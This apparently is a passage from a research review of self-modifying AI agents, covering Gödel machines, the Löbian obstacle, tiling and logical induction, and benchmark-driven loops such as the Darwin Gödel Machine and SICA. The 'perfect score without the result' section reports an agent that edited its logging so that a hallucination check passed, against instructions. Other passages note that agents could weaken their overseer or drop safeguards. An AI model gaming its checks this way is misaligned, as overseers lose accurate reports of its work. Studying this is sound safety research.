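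Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such worst-case limits predict. An agent that exceeds the capacity limit may therefore still perform well, but without this guarantee. The rule also works only if the agent can't weaken the gates, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved how to protect them.

The two-gate rule doesn't protect goals directly, because it reduces error only on what the examples measure. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that capacity also matters for safety because an agent with unlimited capacity may stop generalising from corrections. For example, if the owner corrects the look-up program after it misuses a password five times, a program with enough capacity could memorise those five cases and still misuse the password in a new one.

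### What is proved, assumed and measured

| Effect | Proved | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an untested rule | The survival probability, by multiplication | A constant, independent risk | Nothing: the 1% risk is an illustration |
| Imperfect optimisation | Worst-case loss can grow exponentially | Unlimited self-modification and no human correction | Nothing |
| Selection on noisy scores | The average overstatement in one round | Normally distributed errors and new test items | Scores 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items, 1 to 5 with 256 |
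| Proxy decay | A condition for expected improvement, using approximations | The decay itself, and negligible bias | Nothing |
| Growing capacity | Finite total capacity is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee | Independent examples from an unchanging source | Nothing in the paper's main text |

Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on tasks, not whether any particular rule survived. Their loops edited only instructions, and they did not test agents that use tools or rewrite code. To replace the illustrative 1% with a real figure, researchers would have to follow individual rules and goals through many rewrites, which some experiments on language-model agents have begun to do.

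## Can an agent prove that its rewritten self is safe?

An agent that judges rewrites by test scores can accept bad ones that pass by luck, and these errors build up. An agent that accepted only rewrites it had proved useful would avoid these errors, provided its axioms were true and its proofs valid. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such an agent on paper and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal statement can refer to itself.

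### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that a change to the machine's software would be worth making. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. To become a Gödel machine, the look-up program would need six kinds:

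| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example for the look-up program |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the computer's memory changes from one step to the next | The instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Reward | What counts as a reward and what each action costs | A right answer earns 1 point, and opening a page costs 0.01 |
| Environment | What the machine may assume about the world | The railway's site responds to 99% of requests |
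| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The average of a sum is the sum of the averages |
| Initial state | What the memory contained at the start | The updater's code begins at address 5,000 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected rewards minus costs over the machine's lifetime |

The axioms have to describe the software that contains them. This sounds circular, but a program can include instructions for printing its own code.

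A proof has to end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is the machine's expected utility from that point on. The theorem uses a time t₁ slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time, and the machine abandons the switch if t₁ has already passed.

A machine that doesn't switch to a rewrite keeps running its present software, including the search for other rewrites, so the value of not switching includes the value of waiting for something better. Suppose a rewrite would earn 100 extra points but delete the proof searcher, while the unmodified machine would find a rewrite worth 500 points within an hour. The target theorem, that switching now is worth more than not switching, is then false for the 100-point rewrite, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

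Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The switch is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and initial proof searcher, so the new program may not be the best possible one. The axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware.

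The machine can rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses the same standard. But a proof protects only what the utility function includes. If the look-up program earns points only for right answers, it may be able to give a valid proof that deleting the rule "ask before using a password" saves time and raises its score, and it would then delete the rule.

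### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some limits apply no matter how fast the computer is. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, so a Gödel machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists, but engineers often adopt changes that they have tested and can't prove useful. A Gödel machine can also act on evidence, but only if its axioms already specify how evidence affects the probabilities.

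The search is a more immediate problem. The searcher runs short proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, instead of listing every possible proof. Their instructions can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or turn an observation of the machine's memory into a theorem, but they can't insert an invalid step. The searcher gives each technique a share of the search time equal to a probability fixed in advance, which is lower for longer techniques.

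If there are ten possible instructions, a technique 30 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Even if the technique needed only 30 steps to write its proof, the search could take about 3 × 10³¹ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, that is about a million years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has the best possible order of complexity, but this measure ignores constant factors such as 10³⁰. The machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof.

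Schmidhuber expects some proofs to be easy. For instance, the machine might prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the brief time needed to install the change, without calculating the exact utility of either option. He leaves open which theorems designers should supply as extra axioms to make a machine practical. Hein and Condat later applied the Gödel machine to automated design, in a framework where the machine can also rewrite how it generates designs.

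### The Löbian obstacle

A tiling agent approves successors that share its goals and its standard for approving successors, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same.

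Suppose the look-up program acts only when a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, proves that the act is safe. "Safe" here means that the act never reveals the owner's password. The program is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will perform an act only if T proves that the act is safe.
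2. If T proves that an act is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The program can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 looks just as harmless, but the program has to prove it within T for acts that it hasn't yet examined. If □p stands for "T proves p", as is standard in logic, then T has to prove □p → p for each relevant statement p.

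Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in most cases. It holds for any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

Let p be "script 7 never reveals the password", and suppose the program has never checked script 7. If T doesn't prove p, then by Löb's theorem it doesn't prove □p → p either. This happens if p is false and T proves only true statements, or if p is true but T has no proof of it. If T does prove p, it also proves □p → p, but the program can't establish this without in effect finding a proof of p. It would have to check script 7 itself, along with every other act its successor might consider, so building a successor with a faster proof search would save it no work.

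Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □p → p.
2. Add "p is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove p, because otherwise p would be true.
3. If T doesn't prove p, then adding "p is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
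4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent.
5. Since "p is false" contradicts T, T proves p.

Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* shows how the obstacle affects an agent with a safe default action. One part of the agent proposes actions, each with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that this agent never does worse than its default. But the agent can't use that argument to approve a successor with the same design, because T can't prove that it proves only true statements.

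Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have this problem even when they compare a rewrite with staying the same. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, its searcher could "prove" anything, and the machine might happen to adopt the best possible policy. To rule this out, it would have to prove its axioms consistent, which it can't do, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. On this argument, there might be no proof even for Schmidhuber's doubled subroutine. His optimality theorem is still correct, because it covers only what happens after the machine finds a proof.

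An agent can still approve some rewrites despite this obstacle. If it requires only that the new version be no worse than the old one, it can approve a new sorting routine by proving that the routine always returns the same list as the old one, in the same time. This proof is about the sorting routine, so the agent doesn't have to trust proofs that its successor hasn't found yet.

### The button that nobody presses

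The simplest response is to add the missing assumption, that whatever T proves is true, to T as an axiom. To show what goes wrong, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when.

Each morning, the agent either presses the button or waits until the next day. It may wait only if it can prove that the button will still be pressed eventually. On Monday, it reasons that if it waits, then on Tuesday it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it can safely wait. Its code and situation are the same on every later day, so it reaches the same conclusion each time and never presses the button.

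This is the procrastination paradox. Each day's decision relies on the next day's reasoning, and the agent never acts. In the formal version, pressing is the default action and has a value of 1, while waiting has the value of whatever the agent does next. The new axiom lets T prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. But a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so T can prove everything, including that the default is the worst policy available.

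Without the axiom, the agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes the default action and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a bad decision in this case, and a good solution has to permit harmless rewrites without permitting endless delay. The informal argument for waiting works only if delay doesn't reduce the value of pressing the button. If that value fell by 5% each day, waiting would be worth at most 95% as much as pressing immediately, and the agent would have no argument for waiting.

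A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggests that the agent instead approve any successor that acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. For a goal such as never revealing a password, this works if T proves only true statements, since no agent in the series acts without a proof. The designers have to supply the belief that T is reliable, because the agent can't prove it. The commenter admits that the rule would stop agents from improving their logic. It would also allow the agent in the story to wait forever, because its later self always satisfies the restriction.

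### Weaker successors and limited promises

Another solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the assumption that whatever T₆ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

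But the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. An agent that needed 100 rewrites would have to start at T₁₀₀, so its designers have to choose a limit in advance. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is the opposite of what a self-improving agent needs. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution satisfactory.

They consider an infinite sequence of theories more promising. Fallenstein constructed one in which every theory proves only true statements and can prove that the next theory is reliable. The proof of reliability covers only statements of the form "for every number n, some property holds", where a computer can check the property for any given n. "The program doesn't reveal the password in its first n steps" is such a property. The claim that somebody will eventually press a button doesn't have this form, because no finite number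 of days without a press can refute it.

Fallenstein and Soares outline how to adapt this sequence to an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. With a discount of 0.95 per step, rewards after step 100 add at most about 0.11 to a total that can reach 20, so the agent can check its promises over a finite number of steps and allow for the remainder. The method requires rewards that a computer can calculate exactly.

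Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach uses the same theory for every generation. The theory contains a number κ with no fixed value. Under its trust axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement holds for κ − 1. This axiom is weaker than the one that caused the paradox.

In a simple version, each agent has to prove that its action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose an agent is given that its successor will take over after one step and act only on such a proof. The axiom lets the agent conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent checks the present step itself, which completes the required κ steps. The successor can then use the same argument about its own successor.

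Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the program never concludes exactly what its successor proved, only a version that covers one step fewer. The theory is also consistent, by induction on κ. The axiom is trivially true when κ is 0, and if all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1.

The resulting guarantee is weaker, because the program proves that it is safe for κ steps but can't prove that κ is above 0. People outside the system can see that the proof works for every value of κ and conclude that the program is safe for any number of steps. The program can't draw that conclusion itself, because it would again have to assume that everything its own theory proves is true.

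### Vingean reflection and logical induction

An agent has little reason to build a successor whose every decision it can predict, so it has to judge the successor by more general facts, such as its goals and how it makes decisions. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds more intelligent than one's own. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes two ways such reasoning can fail, inconsistency and excessive caution. The agent with the button is an example of inconsistency, and the Löbian obstacle is an example of excessive caution.

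Probabilities offer a way for an agent to trust its successor without claiming that all the successor's beliefs are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A system that uses this method, called a logical inductor, works like a market for bets that each pay 1 dollar if a statement is true. The price of a bet is the inductor's probability for the statement. Prices change as traders find patterns and proofs.

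An inductor is good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The usual standard for rational probabilities is stricter and requires that nobody be able to construct a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money. An agent that needs time to think can't meet that standard, because someone who could instantly see every consequence of the axioms could always exploit it.

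From this condition, Garrabrant and colleagues derive a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's probability for a statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, suppose the inductor now assigns a probability of 0.6 to the statement that script 7 is safe. If it learned that its probability next month would be above 0.95, it should raise its present one to about 0.95. It treats its later belief as better evidence than its present one, but it doesn't assume that the later belief will be true, which is the assumption that Löb's theorem rules out.

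This property is much weaker than a guarantee that a successor is safe. It concerns beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs can still have the wrong goal. It holds in the limit as n grows, so it doesn't establish how reliable the inductor is on any particular day. Known algorithms for logical induction are also far too slow to use. The property also covers trust only in later stages of the same reasoning process, which a rewrite may replace. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research programme MATS, Demski wants to study when one inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress.

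### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* extends the question to whether people can justifiably trust an AI system and whether it would interfere with people's decisions.

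Some agents fail to tile because their decision procedure gives them a reason to replace it. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that considers only what it can still gain would refuse, so before the toss it has reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself.

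In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its behaviour, because any policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. But the result doesn't address whether an agent can trust a successor it can't predict, because this agent has already chosen every later action.

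The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to co-ordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, it expects 10(1 − r) dollars from green and 5r dollars from red. It therefore chooses red when r is above ⅔, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times.

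For this version, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification, given several assumptions that exclude such co-ordination failures. Their argument compares forcing a particular later action with leaving the later self free to choose:

1. Forcing a later action is worth the same as taking that action later without having forced it.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later action.
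3. The agent expects its later self to choose the later action from that best combination.
4. Leaving its later self free is therefore worth at least as much as forcing any action.

This meets the requirement of Vingean reflection, because the agent knows how its later self will decide without knowing what it will choose. But the theorem allows each self-modification to change only one later response. It also permits changes the agent is indifferent to, and an agent with a harmful goal can satisfy it as easily as one with a good goal.

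Demski and colleagues make an especially strong assumption, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The agent must value "whatever my later self judges best" at least as highly as the best specific combination of actions it can identify now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. If an agent valued the best specific action at 0.8 but its later choice at only 0.7, because it might make a mistake, it would have reason to force its later self to take that action. Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support more realistic results. An unmodified inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for commitments made in advance.

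The 2025 theorems also treat self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain. Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026). This would cover accidents such as the Mars rover's collision with a rock. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

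*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 theorem, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The agent then prefers self-modification by at most ε, so the agent in the example above could gain no more than 0.1 by forcing the action. The paper argues that ε shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

An agent can make serious errors even if its average error falls to zero. If it made a large mistake on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 in the first 10,000 rounds, and their frequency would keep falling towards zero. But a single irreversible rewrite in one of those rounds could end the series. The result also holds only if the agent's choices meet further conditions on how they relate to each other, or if the agent is required to keep exploring. As Everitt and colleagues pointed out, an agent may have reason to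 remove that requirement.

### Does the problem matter for systems that don't use proofs?

Self-modifying systems in use today don't prove that their rewrites are safe. Most use language models and keep or discard each edit based on its benchmark score, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit which edits they accept. Some researchers in the field also question the theorem's importance. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter wonders whether the Löbian obstacle is central, and someone replying reports a loss of interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results may be strong enough and rely on less suspicious assumptions.

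Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect an agent to use it on source code when the agent needs very high confidence in a property of its successor. This is plausible for a long series of rewrites. To keep the total risk of losing a rule below 1% over a billion rewrites, an agent would have to keep the risk in each one below about 10⁻¹¹. The agent would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

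The argument is weaker for language-model agents, because much of their behaviour depends on billions of weights instead of readable rules. Anyone trying to prove such an agent safe would first need a formal definition of safe behaviour for it.

Fallenstein and Soares's button story is a better reply because it requires only that an agent trust its later reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found almost the same procrastination paradox in it. A language-model agent could make a similar mistake without proving anything. It might postpone writing a safety test because it expects its next version to write one. If the next version inherits the same instructions and expectation, it may postpone the test too.

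*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the limits on proof rule out complete certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdict on another system will remain correct after the supervisor modifies itself. Adding a second supervisor to check the first doesn't help, because the same question arises about the second.

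"No general procedure" means that no single method gives the right answer for every possible system. Designers can still choose a system simple enough to check. Schmidhuber similarly considers Rice's theorem, an older result about the limits of analysing programs, irrelevant to a machine that faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The argument about supervisors assumes that every supervisor can modify itself, so it doesn't cover one that stays fixed. People would still need some other way to establish that a fixed supervisor's verdicts are correct.

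## What happens when tests replace proofs?

Programmers who can't prove that a rewrite improves a program can run the new version and see how well it does. Most recent self-modifying agents work this way. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replace the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with test scores, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a testing tool that works well in one set-up may confuse an agent in another.

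These systems share a loop:

1. Choose a parent from the agents tested so far.
2. Have a language model study the parent's code and past results and propose a change.
3. Have the parent make the change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on tasks whose solutions a program can check.
5. Store the copy with its score, or discard it, and begin again.

The loop edits only the prompts, tools and other code around the language model. The model's weights stay the same, so every successor inherits the tendencies the model learned in training.

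Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) described a system of this kind, SICA, in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, published a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Later that year, Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changed how the loop chooses parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then let the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes in *Hyperagents*.

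| System | What the agent can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | Prompts, tools, sub-agents and an overseer that watches for loops | Model weights, scoring formula, rule for choosing parents |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools and workflow | Model weights, tests, rule for choosing parents, the prompt that asks for improvements |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights, rule for choosing parents, the step that directs improvements |
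| Hyperagents | The code that does the task and the code that proposes changes | Model weights, tests, number of rounds, and (in the main experiments) rule for choosing parents |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is deliberately simple. It uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks call for a single-file solution.

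In each round, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results. It describes one general improvement in the form of a feature request, and the parent then writes the code for it. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench a strong agent goes on to a total of 200. (On Polyglot, an agent has to solve over 40% of the first 10 to continue.)

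The system adds a new agent to its archive if the agent's code runs and the agent can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent. The score matters later, when the system chooses parents by giving each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here, a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The left-hand factor favours high scores, and the right-hand factor favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

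| Agent | Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

The system has already explored four variants of the best agent, so that agent is less likely to become a parent than the second best. Even the weakest agent has some chance of being chosen, which let the SWE-bench run recover from bad edits. Two ancestors of the final agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

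On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the share solved rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents had learned to view files by line number, to replace a single passage of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Selecting on noisy scores tends to overstate performance, which could explain the gap between 38.0% and 30.7%, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Performance still more than doubled, which is far too much to attribute to luck. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

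Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the edits help in other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using that model. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained little from its edits when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the original agent, a difference of two or three tasks. Some of the edits therefore seem to have made up for weaknesses of a particular model.

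### What the archive and the self-editing contributed

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

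Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every later one. When the original agent made every edit, the system reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so roughly two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the agents getting better at editing themselves. Letting improved agents make the edits added another 11 points and raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%.

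The comparison doesn't hold spending constant. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000. The cheaper versions might have narrowed the gap with the same budget, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that those versions' progress had slowed or stalled. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, while 60 Polyglot tasks using o3-mini cost $5. This difference helps explain why the team repeated only the Polyglot runs.

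### A perfect score without the result

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the agents. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the tool's output. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, by checking its logs for certain markers.

After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67 and had reduced the fault. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. In only two edits, it had changed its logging so that the markers that the check counted no longer appeared, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

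Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed this by reading the code, and call it objective hacking. They had hidden the check's code from the agents, and report that objective hacking happened more often when they left it visible. Objective hacking doesn't require an agent to intend deception, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. Here, choosing the highest scorer would have meant choosing the agent with the disabled check over the one that had made real progress.

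They found no such behaviour in the main experiments. The model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests, so an agent could have stored the answers, but they found no sign of this when they checked manually. The gains on other benchmarks also make it unlikely that stored answers explain the results.

### SICA and the price of a correct answer

SICA always uses the best agent so far as the parent. "Best" depends on a formula that rewards cheap and fast work as well as correct answers:

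U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its total. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 for the correct answer, 0.2 for cost and 0.125 for time, or 0.825 in total. An agent that immediately submits a wrong answer at no cost gets about 0.5, the same as one that takes nearly 300 seconds and $10 to answer correctly. Robeyns and colleagues don't report an agent that exploited this, but it illustrates how the weights in a score determine how far speed and low cost can make up for a wrong answer.

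Over 15 rounds of editing, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose unevenly from 17% to 51%. It was 47% in round 9, fell to 27% by round 13, and peaked at 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the peak is the highest of 16 measurements, so it probably overstates the real improvement somewhat. The average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds.

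SICA gained much less on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. On two sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, the model o3-mini scored 87% and 79% alone, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's reasoning. Editing the code around a model helps most on tasks where the model needs tools and organisation, and may worsen its performance on other tasks.

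SICA's overseer is a language model that watches the agent work and can stop it if it gets stuck or strays from its task. The agent can edit the overseer, and the scoring formula has no term for how well the overseer works. An edit that weakened the overseer would lower the score only if the agent then solved fewer problems, spent more or took longer.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself, since both involve editing code. This assumption sometimes fails, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a response to the mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores a parent agent by the results of its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor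 and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A scores 50% and its two children score 44% and 41%, while agent B scores 40% and its children score 54% and 56%. A is the better programmer, but B's clade (B and its children) has a simple average of 50%, compared with 45% for A's, so B is the more promising parent.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks (56.7%). That machine used a different model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their scores don't show which method of choosing parents is better.

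The clade measure is an improvement in one respect, because it accounts for what an agent's edits lead to. But it still adds up benchmark results. If B's descendants did well partly because B had dropped a safeguard that would have slowed them down, their success would still raise B's score.

### When the agent can edit how it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt that asks for improvements is about coding, and the agents can't change it. That suits coding benchmarks, but getting better at writing poems wouldn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent puts a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes, in one program that the meta agent can edit. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

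Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks the agents hadn't seen.

| Task | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, with its prompt adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
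| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and an existing reviewing program written by people scores 0.630. Hyperagents' results don't differ to a statistically significant degree from those of the version adapted by hand, so the main benefit is that nobody had to adapt the system. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is no better than the original system.

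The evidence that the improvement procedure itself improved comes from moving it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on the other two tasks, stopped them from changing further, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The table shows how much the graders gained:

| What they transferred | Median gain after 50 rounds |
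|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 |
| Only the meta agent | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, meta agents had added a record of each version's scores and a memory for notes on what had worked, and both were useful on the new task. But when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch reached 0.610 and the transferred ones 0.640, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred procedure gave a head start, but the experiment doesn't establish that it leads to a better final score. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so there is no sign yet that improvement keeps accelerating.

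In a separate experiment, the agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. Their starting rule, random choice, averaged 0.428 over the two original tasks. The rules they wrote averaged 0.491, and the researchers' fixed rule averaged 0.532. None of these differences is statistically significant.

### Later systems

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the second step of the loop. Most earlier systems base each edit on one failed attempt. This system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on the set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

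Other systems change when edits happen or how the loop evaluates them. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), edits its own tools while working on a task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that gives an opinion before the full test, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports that the reviewer evolves along with the coding agent. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

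### What the SWE-bench scores are worth

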